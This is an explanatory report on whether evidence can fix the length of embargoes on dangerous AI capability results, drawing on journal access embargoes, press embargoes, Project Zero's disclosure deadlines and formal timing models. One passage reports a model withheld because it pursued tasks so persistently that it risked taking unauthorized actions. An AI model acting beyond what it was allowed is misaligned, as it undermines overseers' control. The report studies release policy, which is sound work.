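# Can evidence set the length of a publication embargo on dangerous AI capability research?

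## What a publication embargo is and what setting one by evidence would mean

A publication embargo is a period during which the holder of a piece of information stops others from reading or reporting it. Scientific publishers, press officers, software security teams and AI companies all impose embargoes, for different purposes. A journal may make non-subscribers wait twelve months to protect its income, while a security researcher may wait ninety days before describing a flaw in a web browser so that the browser's maker has time to fix it.

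Publication embargoes now have a new use in AI research. Some findings about what AI systems can do would help criminals or hostile states as well as everyone else, and the people who hold such findings sometimes withhold them temporarily. If they do so for a set time, they have to choose a length, such as six weeks, ninety days or a year. The question is whether they can use any evidence to make that choice. Journals and security teams have been setting such periods for much longer, so it helps to know their practices first.

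### Access embargoes

An access embargo is a period after publication, ending on a set date, during which only those who pay can read a journal article. Subscribers and anyone who buys a single copy can read the article from the first day, so it is not secret. The embargo keeps out readers whose universities or employers do not subscribe. It gives libraries a reason to keep paying, which benefits the publisher and often a learned society that owns the journal.

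Many access embargoes apply to green open access, in which authors place a free copy of their article in a repository, an online archive that a university or a research field maintains. The copy is usually the accepted manuscript, the text after peer review but before typesetting. Under the rules in Taylor & Francis' *Sharing versions of your journal article*, authors may deposit that manuscript at any time, but only people on the university's network may open it until the embargo ends. The embargo period starts when the final version appears online. Authors may post the same manuscript on a personal website as soon as the article is published, so the embargo only partly restricts access. Taylor & Francis justifies the embargo in *Our position on open research* by arguing that green open access cannot sustain itself and relies on a healthy subscription business.

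Other journals make their own articles free to read after a delay. Laakso and Björk (2013), in *Delayed Open Access*, identified 492 such journals, which published 111,312 articles in 2011. Of those articles, 77.8% became free within 12 months and 85.4% within 24.

Archives of older journals use a moving wall, which is the gap between a journal's newest issue and the newest issue that the archive's readers can open. JSTOR (2026), a large digital archive, says the gap is usually three to five years, and Hawksworth explains on the University of Liverpool's library help pages that each journal's publisher sets it. The wall moves by whole calendar years. Ex Libris' *JSTOR coverage information*, a help page from a library software company, gives the example of a three-year wall in July 2025, when readers could open issues up to December 2021. Under that rule, all the 2022 issues open together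 in January 2026. An article from January 2022 has then waited four years and one from December 2022 only a little over three, although both were under the same three-year wall.

For green open access, publishers commonly set embargoes of 6 to 12 months in science and medicine and more than 12 months in the social sciences and humanities. Taylor & Francis typically sets 12 and 18 months respectively. Elsevier's *Sharing and hosting policy FAQs* gives a typical range of 12 to 24 months, with some embargoes shorter or longer. Some publishers set no embargo, and Emory Libraries' *Publishers and Journals Allowing Immediate Sharing of Author Accepted Manuscripts* lists them for researchers whose funders require immediate access. One such funder, the US National Institutes of Health, used to allow a 12-month embargo but stopped doing so for manuscripts accepted from 1 July 2025, according to Becker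 Medical Library's *NIH Public Access Policy for Publications*.

### Press embargoes

A press embargo sets when reporters can publish news about a journal article. The journal shows them the article some days before publication, and they agree to report nothing until a stated hour. Everyone else waits, including reporters who have not agreed to the terms. The early access gives reporters time to read the work and call other scientists about it, which the journal hopes will make coverage fuller and more accurate. The embargo ends at the stated hour, whatever else has happened.

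This practice does not depend on subscriptions. PLOS makes its articles free to everyone from the moment of publication, yet PLOS's *Embargo Policy* requires reporters to wait until 2 p.m. Eastern time that day to publish their stories. These embargoes are also much shorter. The Council of Science Editors' *2.6 Responsibilities to the Media* recommends giving the press one week's notice. EurekAlert! (2018), a service that distributes science news releases, allows up to two weeks, while the *Science* family of journals allows four days. When EurekAlert! asked its registered reporters in 2017 what length was reasonable, most said five days was best.

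### Disclosure deadlines

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Many finders set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. People in this field also use the term "embargo". *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the coordination centre CERT/CC, lists among the awkward cases a second report of a flaw that is "already under embargo". Someone else may have found the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, and an attacker could do the same.

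The best-known deadline is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products. The policy gives the product's maker, the vendor, 90 days to supply a fix. If the vendor does so in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users can install it first. For example, a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77. A flaw still unfixed on day 90 becomes public that day, unless the vendor asks for a grace period and can deliver the fix within 14 more days. If Project Zero finds that attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

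During the wait, almost nobody outside the team and the vendor knows the details. Even the people running the flawed product do not, though the wait is meant to protect them by allowing a fix to arrive before attackers learn of the flaw. Willis (2025), a member of the team, describes a partial form of secrecy that Project Zero has also been trying since 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The holder of a result can therefore disclose that it exists and delay only the part that would help an attacker.

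A disclosure deadline also has a different purpose from an access embargo. A publisher sets an access embargo because it wants a delay, while the finder of a flaw sets a deadline to stop the vendor from waiting too long. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that, before it adopted deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the timing for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

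### Publication delays for dangerous results

A publication embargo is a period during which a researcher or company withholds a finished result, or its dangerous details, from everyone outside a chosen group. Biologists have argued about embargoes on dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. In AI, an embargo would apply to capability results. A capability result can be a demonstration that an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, a method for making a system do so, or a dangerous discovery made by an AI system.

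As a harmless example, suppose a team discovers that an ordinary chatbot, given certain instructions, can work out the master code of a popular brand of bicycle lock. Their paper would contain the claim that this is possible, the instructions, and perhaps a list of the chatbots that can do it. The team could hold back the whole paper or only the instructions. They might tell only the lock-maker and the companies behind the chatbots.

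An access embargo would be useless here, because a thief with a university login or the price of one article could read the instructions on the first day. A publication delay withholds them from thieves, but also from cyclists, rival lock-makers and other researchers who might have found a remedy. Cyclists gain if the manufacturer replaces the locks before somebody else discovers the trick. The team or its employer may also gain, because competitors don't have the findings it withholds.

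How the embargo ends is the least settled part. The team could set a date, or never publish. It could also choose event-triggered release, which means publishing when a stated condition is met, such as the lock-maker finishing its recall. Project Zero's rule combines a date with an event by setting publication for 30 days after a fix, or for day 90 if no fix has arrived. Without such a deadline, whoever has to bring about the event controls the length of the embargo, and a slow lock-maker could leave its customers uninformed for years.

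### Withholding a paper, withholding a model, postponing training

News reports apply the word "delay" to three things that AI companies do, and the differences matter for what any evidence can show.

When a company withholds a paper, outsiders cannot read how the finding works, even though staff may already be using it in products. In April 2025, Investing.com relayed a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind reportedly wanted to stay ahead of competitors, so the length of its embargo is no guide to how long a dangerous finding should stay private.

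A company can also withhold the trained model itself, so that outsiders cannot use it even if they know how it works. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It pursued its tasks more persistently than before, and the company had to weigh that gain against the risk of the model taking unauthorized actions. Staged release is a milder form of withholding, in which the developer makes a system or its details available in steps, to more people or at greater strength each time.

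Postponing training is different again, because no finished system exists yet. Coverage of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how easily a delay in training can be confused with a delay in release. The headline *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) could describe a finished model kept off the market, and the article's summary mentions a delayed release. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports more specifically that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first large stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he might extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security by then did not satisfy him.

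In the bicycle-lock case, withholding the paper stops people from copying its instructions, but any customer of the chatbot may still stumble on them. Withholding the chatbot prevents that, but a rival company may sell one that is just as capable. Postponing training means that nobody, including the company's own staff, can yet use its chatbot to open the lock. A figure for how soon outsiders rediscover a written method would be relevant to how long to withhold the paper, but hardly relevant to how long to postpone training.

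### Three tests for a length

Evidence can show that a delay does some good without showing how long the delay should be. A study might prove that telling the lock-maker first prevents thefts but leave open whether to wait a month or a year before publishing. A length rests fully on evidence if it passes three tests.

The first is that a measured quantity determines it, through a stated rule that converts the measurement into a number of days. If recalls of bicycle locks take 80 days on average, and the team's rule is to wait for one average recall, the delay is 80 days. EurekAlert!'s survey of reporters is a measurement, but no such rule connects the five days they preferred with the four days or two weeks in force. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90 days to the rest of the company, it described the figure as "middle-of-the-road" and felt that it was reasonably calibrated for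 the industry at the time. Another well-known programme, ZDI, allowed 120 days. Google relied on experienced judgement, which may be good, but nobody derived the 90 days from a measurement.

It must also be true that a different measurement would have changed the length, which excludes data that someone found after choosing the number. Round figures give reason to doubt that this condition was met. In an earlier sample that Laakso and Björk cite, of articles published in 2006 by 234 journals that open their contents after a delay, 81.2% of the articles had an embargo of 12 months. It would be odd if so many journals had each measured their own risk of losing subscribers and arrived at the same length. This does not prove that nobody measured anything, because publishers may round their results or follow a funder's limit. Project Zero's rule comes closer to meeting the condition, because evidence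 of live attacks cuts the deadline from 90 days to seven, although both numbers remain matters of judgement.

The last test is whether somebody checks the results afterwards and could revise the embargo's length in response. Project Zero counted 1,927 vulnerabilities between February 2015 and July 2025, and reports that vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a fix. Few others who set embargoes publish anything as concrete. But these figures only measure how often vendors meet the deadline. Finding out whether 60 or 120 days would have protected users better would require comparing the attacks that followed under different deadlines.

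A length can partly pass these tests, because data may rule out some lengths without singling out one. For example, if no lock-maker has ever completed a recall in under 40 days, a one-week delay will protect few cyclists. With event-triggered release, the holder instead needs to know whether the event has happened and, if there is a backstop date, how long to allow for the event.

### Two premises to test

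Discussions of embargo lengths often start from the belief that the lengths of journal embargoes have no empirical support. Critics say that publishers never justified them with data, and the two sides still dispute whether free copies reduce journal subscriptions. Elsevier calls its embargo periods "evidence-based" and says that publishers should ideally set them title by title, but its FAQs give neither figures nor a rule for using figures to set an embargo's length.

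The other belief is that revenue-side evidence, meaning data on how delay affects income, is stronger than harm-side evidence, meaning data on the damage that publication causes or delay prevents. One reason to expect this is that publishers and AI companies keep accounts, while thieves do not report where they learned a method and prevented thefts leave no record. But a publisher can count every cancelled subscription without knowing whether a shorter embargo caused any of them, and security teams do sometimes record the date when attackers began to use a flaw.

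## Theory: what would have to be measured to choose a length

Economists and AI researchers have devised mathematical models that could be used to calculate an embargo's length from measurements. Most of the models require the same few quantities: how much damage publication would do, how much would be lost by waiting, how quickly attackers would find the result themselves, and how long defenders need to prepare.

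### A deadline that hurries the vendor

The standard model of disclosure timing is in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008). A coordinator such as CERT/CC learns of a software flaw and decides how long to wait before telling the public. The vendor decides when to release a patch, an update that removes the flaw. Working faster costs the vendor more, but attackers may find the flaw during a longer wait and harm its customers. The vendor bears only part of the customers' losses, so without a deadline it will usually release the patch later than would be best for vendor and customers together.

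Once a flaw is public, attackers no longer have to find it, so customers without a patch lose more and the vendor's share of those losses grows. A vendor that expects publication on a certain day therefore has a reason to finish the patch before then. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch, but less than it would prefer. Arora and colleagues also considered patches of varying quality, and found that a longer wait does not always produce a better one. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the flawed feature, the coordinator should shorten the wait further.

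To get a number of days from this model, a coordinator would have to know how much hurrying costs the vendor, what share of the losses the vendor bears, and how likely attackers are to find the flaw in any given week. The theory shows which way the best deadline moves as these quantities change, but doesn't give their values. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that theorists treated the chance of discovery as a given. That paper studies what happened when a new AI model raised the chance for one group of companies.

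*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) adds a hacker who can spend resources searching for unknown flaws, and users who install an update only if it seems worth the trouble. Releasing an update also discloses the flaw. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker's search takes few resources. Secrecy then protects few people, because the hacker will easily find a flaw and attack anyway, whereas it protects many if the search takes a lot of resources.

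### Why the balance differs between fields

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, for several months. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who built a copy, objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports this objection and warns against applying conclusions from software to other fields, because how much publication helps attackers relative to defenders varies from field to field.

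The harm from publication depends on who learns something new. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway, or if they cannot understand or apply it. Those in between gain most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". In the bicycle-lock case, this would be a thief who can follow the instructions but would never have worked them out. The harm also depends on what is published, since ready-made code helps people with little skill, while a scientific insight helps those who were close to reaching it themselves.

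Defenders benefit under stricter conditions. They must not already know about the danger, they must be able to use the information, and an effective remedy must be possible. The remedy then has to reach the people at risk, which is much easier if one company can change its website than if millions of owners have to act.

Software meets these conditions unusually well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. In biology, there may be no fix to wait for, since some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Flaws in locks can be laborious to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication in nuclear engineering clearly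 helps attackers more than defenders, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help neighbouring countries build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe place AI nearer to the difficult cases, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Detectors help only partly. The developers of Grover, a system that writes fake news, found that articles which had slipped past a detector were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They based this on the properties of each field, not on a count of attacks, and they set aside the wider benefits of open science.

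They also reject the common argument that a group should publish because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, nobody would wait, so researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their framework therefore counts only rediscovery by attackers, and a rival scientist's plan to publish does not justify publishing first.

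### A simple timing model

The following model is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. The team that can open a popular bicycle lock has privately warned the lock-maker and must decide when to publish. Let

- *h* be the monthly harm from thefts if the instructions are public and the old locks are still in use;
- *c* be the monthly cost of delay, for instance to researchers who could have built on the finding;
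- *r* be the monthly rate at which thieves silently rediscover the trick;
- *D* be the number of months the lock-maker needs to replace the locks.

Suppose the team has waited *t* months and the old locks are still in use. The chance that no thief has found the trick is e^(−*rt*). Another month of secrecy prevents harm of *h* if no thief has found it, and prevents nothing if one has, because in this model a silent rediscovery does as much harm as publication. On average, another month therefore prevents harm of *h* × e^(−*rt*) and causes a loss of *c*. These are equal when *t* = ln(*h*/*c*)/*r*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Beyond that point, which can be called the rediscovery limit, the loss from waiting is greater than the harm it prevents.

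After *D* months the new locks are in place, and publication no longer does harm. If *h* exceeds *c*, the team should therefore wait until *D* or the rediscovery limit, whichever comes first. Otherwise it should publish at once. The rediscovery limit, in months, is as follows.

| Harm relative to cost of delay (*h*/*c*) | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 23 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 46 | 18 |

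At *r* = 0.1 thieves take ten months on average to find the trick, and at *r* = 0.25 they take four.

Measurements of *D* and *r* can put an upper limit on the delay even without a good estimate of *h*. If the lock-maker needs six months, the team has no reason to wait longer, however much harm the thefts would do. Rediscovery gives a softer limit because it still depends on *h*, though only logarithmically. At *r* = 0.25, a tenfold increase in harm adds about nine months to the limit.

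However, neither measurement can show that any delay is warranted. If *h* is smaller than *c*, the right delay is zero, whatever *D* and *r* are. Even if the team knew to the day how long recalls take, to justify waiting it would still need some evidence that the thefts would cost more than the delay.

An embargo of roughly the right length can prevent nearly as much loss as one of exactly the right length. Suppose public instructions would cost cyclists $30,000 a month, delay costs $10,000 a month, replacement takes six months and *r* is 0.25. Publishing at once causes a loss of $180,000. Waiting until the rediscovery limit of 4.4 months reduces the expected loss to about $144,000, and waiting the full six months reduces it to about $147,000. Compared with publishing at 4.4 months, waiting seven weeks too long adds only 2% to the loss, while not delaying adds 25%. Evidence too rough to fix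 a date may still be good enough to choose between no delay, a few months and several years.

The cost *c* has to cover everyone's losses, including those of people outside the organisation that decides. As Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an AI laboratory can earn money by restricting access to a model, and may then prefer more restriction than is good for society. If such a laboratory profited from delay and counted only its own gains and losses, it would never have a financial reason to publish.

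### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that one silent thief does as much harm as publication. A single gang would usually steal fewer bicycles than all the thieves who might read the paper, many of whom could never have found the trick themselves. In software, according to research that Mosk cites, attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Suppose *h*/*c* is 3 and a silent rediscovery does only half the harm of publication. Secrecy then prevents harm of at least 1.5*c* every month, even if a thief certainly knows the trick, and the rediscovery limit disappears. At this ratio, the limit exists only if a silent rediscovery does more than two-thirds of the harm of publication. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is nine-tenths. Security researchers have measured how often people rediscover software flaws, but the holder cannot use such a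 figure to decide when to end a delay without also knowing who the rediscoverers are and how widely they would use what they found.

Rediscovery may also speed up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents now let many people find the same software flaw independently and cheaply. If *r* starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 each month, the rediscovery limit for *h*/*c* = 3 falls from 11 months to 6.6. Relying on a constant rate would be worse still if a rival company published an equally capable model, because many attackers would gain the ability on the same day.

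Private warnings can leak. A leak has the same effect as a rediscovery, so its rate adds to *r*. If the team warns ten organisations and each has a 1% chance per month of leaking the secret, *r* rises from 0.1 to about 0.2 and the rediscovery limit halves. Warning more defenders may shorten *D*, but it also shortens how long the secret is likely to last.

In the simple model, *D* depends only on the lock, so the lock-maker would work equally fast with or without a deadline. Arora and colleagues argue that a deadline makes vendors work faster. If so, repair times from vendors who had no deadline are a poor guide to *D*, because those vendors may have taken longer than they needed.

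*D* also depends on how much other work the defenders have. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, modelled organisations as queues in which newly found flaws arrive and repair teams clear them at a limited rate. The queue is stable while flaws arrive more slowly than teams can repair them, but the backlog grows for as long as they arrive faster. A vendor that can repair 20 flaws a month but receives 25 will have 60 waiting after a year, and the next flaw to arrive will wait three months before anyone starts on it. Faghani chose the values used in the simulations, so the results show how AI could lengthen repairs but are not evidence that it has. Mosk found no such slowdown among the large technology companies that had early access to a powerful model, although they disclosed more than twice as many flaws.

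Some dangers have no defence, which makes *D* infinite. If rediscovery is also slow or limited to a few people, the model gives no reason to publish for many years, if ever. Strictly, the holder is then considering permanent secrecy rather than an embargo. The model also leaves out any help that publication gives to defenders. Cyclists who read about the trick could buy another lock, and an outside engineer might think of a cheap remedy that the lock-maker had missed. When publication shortens the time to a defence, the case for delay is weaker than the formula implies.

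### Buffers and head starts for AI

For AI, some authors have started from the attackers' side and asked how long a dangerous capability will remain scarce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner starts from the falling cost of reproducing a given capability. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner argues that trying to keep the capability from criminals indefinitely would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail. She proposes treating the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its appearance in widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping electricity companies improve their security or by stockpiling protective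 equipment against an epidemic. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define such adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone when a capability becomes widely available, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier so that defenders start sooner. In the bicycle-lock model, a forecast lets defenders get through part of *D* before there is any result to withhold. If a defence takes twelve months and defenders have eight months' warning, the delay has to cover only the remaining four. Toner gives no figure for the length of a buffer and accepts that it may be too short for the work required. Several groups have estimated how far openly available models lag behind the leading models, but setting a delay from such an estimate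 would still require a separate estimate of *D*.

Two theoretical models from 2026 describe a developer that gives a new AI system to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone. In both, the developer withholds a trained system, not a paper, and the defenders can use the system before its general release.

Commey calculates the chance that this head start achieves anything. Defenders must finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate μ per year, adversaries acquire a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

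μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months. A one-year window then has a 0.11 probability of success. Extending the window hardly helps, because even an endless one would have a probability of only 0.111. The remedy in such a case is to speed up the defenders.

Commey also asks whom the restriction delays. A hostile state may be able to steal a model or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital cannot. Restriction can therefore delay the hospital longer than the state. This alone does not justify release, which would also help many casual criminals who have no other source.

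A fuller version of the model compares this head start with permanent control and with two kinds of immediate public release. With Commey's baseline values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the window was the best policy in 31% of cases, often by a tiny margin. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges and in 32% when they varied over wide ones, so the result depends heavily on which ranges are considered plausible. The quantities that Commey lists as still unmeasured include the time attackers need to obtain a substitute and the time defenders take to turn access into working protection, which are closely related to *r* and *D*.

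Landolt and colleagues come closer to naming a number of days. They model a contest between a defender and an attacker in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then install it over about nine weeks, a figure they took from industry data on repair times. The attacker needs fewer steps and can also study a finished patch to learn what it repairs. Each step has some probability of succeeding in each round, and that probability rises when a player gains access to a better AI model.

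If the attacker and the defender receive the new model at the same time, attacks become more frequent and the defender is hardly better off. Giving it to the defender first helps. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026 so that they could look for flaws, the best head start was 24 rounds, or 168 days. With that head start, the frequency of attacks was 0.27, compared with 0.34 under immediate public release.

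The figure of 168 days is less certain than it looks. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the losses from delay, so they tried a range of values and chose one from the middle of those for which a limited window is best. The probabilities came from the language model GPT-5.1, which played five security experts judging the results of published tests. The best window was 24 rounds in a contest over two flaws, but 12 rounds with only one flaw. The researchers claim to have identified a good strategy, not a precise duration. Their more robust finding is that some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the trials in which they varied the estimated probabilities.

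### Four rules for ending a delay

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a paper on AI-generated images, sound and text, lists several ways to time a release. Each requires different evidence.

| Rule | When publication happens | What the holder needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | On a date chosen at the start | How long defences take, how much that varies, and how fast attackers rediscover such results |
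| Periodic review | When a scheduled review finds the risk low enough | How far defences have advanced, and what level of risk is acceptable |
| Event-triggered release | When a stated event occurs | Whether the event has occurred and, for a backstop date, how long it might take |
| Staged release | In steps, by date or by event | What misuse each step causes, and whether it predicts the effects of the next |

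Setting a fixed term requires the most foresight. Knowing the average is not enough because cases differ. If half of all recalls take 60 days and half take 100, an embargo of the average length, 80 days, will be 20 days too long for half the locks and 20 days too short for the rest. The holder must also decide which mistake is worse. But a fixed date is easy for outsiders to check, and it maintains the pressure that Arora and colleagues consider essential.

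Under periodic review, the holder reassesses the risk at intervals, such as every two months, instead of relying on a single forecast. These reviews reveal more about defenders' progress than attackers'. The lock-maker can report how many locks it has replaced, but thieves who have found the trick will keep quiet. If the holder has not decided beforehand what would justify release, each review can end in another postponement.

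Event-triggered release needs the least forecasting if the event is easy to verify. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of someone else replicating or publicising the same technology, after which there is little left to protect. A holder can also watch for a fix to be completed, which makes publication safe. Commey recommends tying a defender's head start to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, and reviewing the decision if a comparable foreign model appears or defenders fail to deploy what they promised. Choosing a backstop date requires the same data as choosing a fixed term.

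A developer can gather evidence through staged release by publishing a weak version, looking for misuse and then deciding whether to publish a stronger one. But this works only if misuse appears quickly, if somebody can detect it, and if the weak version attracts the same people as the strong one would. Stages are also hard to reverse. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "access ratchet": once a technology is easy to use and criminals have found it profitable, withdrawing it is much harder than withholding it would have been.

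All four rules are vulnerable to what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem, in which some researchers may agree to hold back a certain kind of work while others ignore the agreement and gain a competitive advantage. In the bicycle-lock case, a second team could publish the instructions tomorrow, which would end the first team's delay under any of the rules.

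## Journal embargoes: surveys, usage counts and trials on lost subscriptions

Journal publishers can count their cancelled subscriptions, but the usual access embargoes of 6, 12 and 24 months came mostly from bargaining and imitation. Researchers studied the embargoes afterwards, usually by surveying librarians or counting downloads rather than measuring lost subscriptions.

### How 6, 12 and 24 months became standard

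Some of the earliest embargoes were voluntary. *Summary paper from the Publishing Research Consortium* (Prosser, 2007) quotes a history of HighWire Press, Stanford University's journal-hosting service. Three representatives of well-known scientific journals suggested to HighWire's other publishers that they open their back issues after 6 or 12 months. The representatives expected no significant loss because they thought libraries subscribed for the newest issues. By 2005, about 220 journals had followed the suggestion.

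Oxford University Press had some data when it made a similar decision. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, recalls in the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that the press's journals director had studied the readership of *The EMBO Journal*. Most reading took place within three months of publication, and usage did not detectably rise when articles became free, so free access after a delay looked safe. But the study came before Google had indexed all of Oxford's journals, and a commenter on the blog points out that indexing greatly increased demand from readers outside subscribing institutions. Davis adds that publishers chose most embargo lengths with little supporting data and have seldom adjusted them since.

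Funders then began to set limits. In 2004 a committee of the US House of Representatives urged the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to make articles from its grants free to read after six months. The NIH's first policy, in 2005, asked authors to deposit their manuscripts and allowed a wait of up to 12 months. Congress made deposit compulsory from 2008 and kept the 12-month limit. Kent Anderson, a journal publisher, describes this limit in The Scholarly Kitchen (2012) as a compromise that gave the public access after a reasonable time and let publishers recover their costs. Many other funders copied it, and bills to halve it never became law.

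In 2016 a working group of publishers, funders and librarians examined how journal embargo lengths had been chosen. According to *Report from the Embargo Workgroup* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2016), the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, set a six-month limit in 2006 because, as a funder, it could set whatever limit it wanted. *The Lancet* chose six months because its competitors had, and because its managers judged that its subscription base could withstand the embargo, which they were free to reverse. The Finch Group, which advised the British government in 2012, proposed 12 months for the arts and humanities without basing the figure on usage or competition.

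The bargaining was most visible in Britain. In July 2012 Research Councils UK, which represented the public research funders, announced embargo limits of six months for science and 12 for the humanities and social sciences. Parallel Parliament's *Research Councils UK* (2013) records a House of Lords debate in which a speaker objected that the councils were demanding an instant change, whereas the government had favoured starting with longer embargoes and shortening them gradually. Times Higher Education's *Gold open access preference is mistaken, say MPs* (2013) reports that the councils doubled both limits for a five-year transition after pressure from publishers and the government. The limit for biomedicine stayed at six months.

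Under the new rules, the limit for an article also depended on whether its publisher offered gold open access, in which the publisher makes the article free at once, usually for a fee. According to a chart in the House of Commons Business, Innovation and Skills Committee's *Open Access* (2013), if the publisher offered this option but the funder had no money for the fee, the article could stay under embargo for 12 to 24 months. If the publisher didn't offer it, the limit was six months, or 12 for work funded by the arts and social science councils. Alicia Wise, then director of universal access at Elsevier, told the committee that the Finch Group had intended the short limit as "a stick to beat them with", to push publishers into offering the gold option. Whether a publisher offers that option does not show how many subscribers a journal would lose under a six-month or a 24-month embargo.

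American policy came closer to using evidence. In February 2013 the White House directed roughly two dozen federal agencies to adopt a default embargo of 12 months. An essay in The Scholarly Kitchen traces this figure to the NIH, whose 12-month policy had been in force for years without any publisher presenting concrete evidence of lost subscriptions. Anyone with evidence could petition for a different length in a particular field. However, the NIH's experience could only suggest that 12 months was tolerable, since nobody had tried a six-month embargo or none on the same scale.

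The next policies abolished the wait. Plan S, which a group of mainly European funders announced in 2018, required immediate free access. Springer Nature asked for a six-month embargo for highly selective journals, which bear most of their costs before they accept an article, but Robert-Jan Smits, the plan's former lead architect, replied that embargoes served publishers and did nothing for science (Times Higher Education, *Open access*, 2019). In 2021 three European associations of universities and research bodies called on all publishers to end embargoes (Price, *Joint Statement by Three European Organizations*, 2021). In an August 2022 memorandum, the White House told American agencies to drop the 12-month wait by the end of 2025, which led to the NIH's change in July 2025.

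All the studies below predate the NIH's change, so none measures its effect. Any cancellations may take years to appear, because libraries often buy journals in large packages and the change covers only new articles. A researcher could compare journals that publish many NIH-funded articles with similar journals that publish few, and follow both groups through several rounds of renewals. If immediate access leads libraries to cancel subscriptions, the first group should lose more.

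### What librarians said they would do

Beckett and Inger (2006), in *Self-Archiving and Journal Subscriptions*, tried to predict cancellations. A consortium of publishers and learned societies commissioned the study. Beckett and Inger showed 424 librarians sets of unnamed products and asked them to pick their most and least preferred in each set. The products differed in quality, price, delay, reliability, the version of the article, and the share of a journal's articles that they included. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much weight librarians gave each feature. Quality received 24% of the weight, price 19% and delay 18%.

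They then used the weights to predict how many librarians would prefer free copies in repositories to a paid journal with the same articles. The following figures assume that 40% of the journal's articles have a free, peer-reviewed copy.

| Embargo on the free copies | Prefer the free copies | Prefer the journal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% |
| 6 months | 53% | 47% |
| 12 months | 44% | 56% |
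| 24 months | 37% | 63% |

This study comes closest of the publishers' studies to supplying an embargo length. A publisher could set the embargo just long enough for most librarians to prefer the journal, which is about eight months by interpolation. But that length depends heavily on how many authors deposit free copies of their work. If every article has a free copy, most librarians prefer the journal only at 24 months, the longest embargo in the study.

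Preferences also do not translate into cancellations. Beckett and Inger warn against reading the shares as percentages of subscriptions lost, partly because libraries hold different numbers of journals, and they trust the trends more than the absolute figures. They told librarians to assume that all the products were equally easy to find and equally well preserved, but free copies may be scattered across many repositories. Librarians also do not have to choose between a subscription and free copies, since readers can use the free copies either way.

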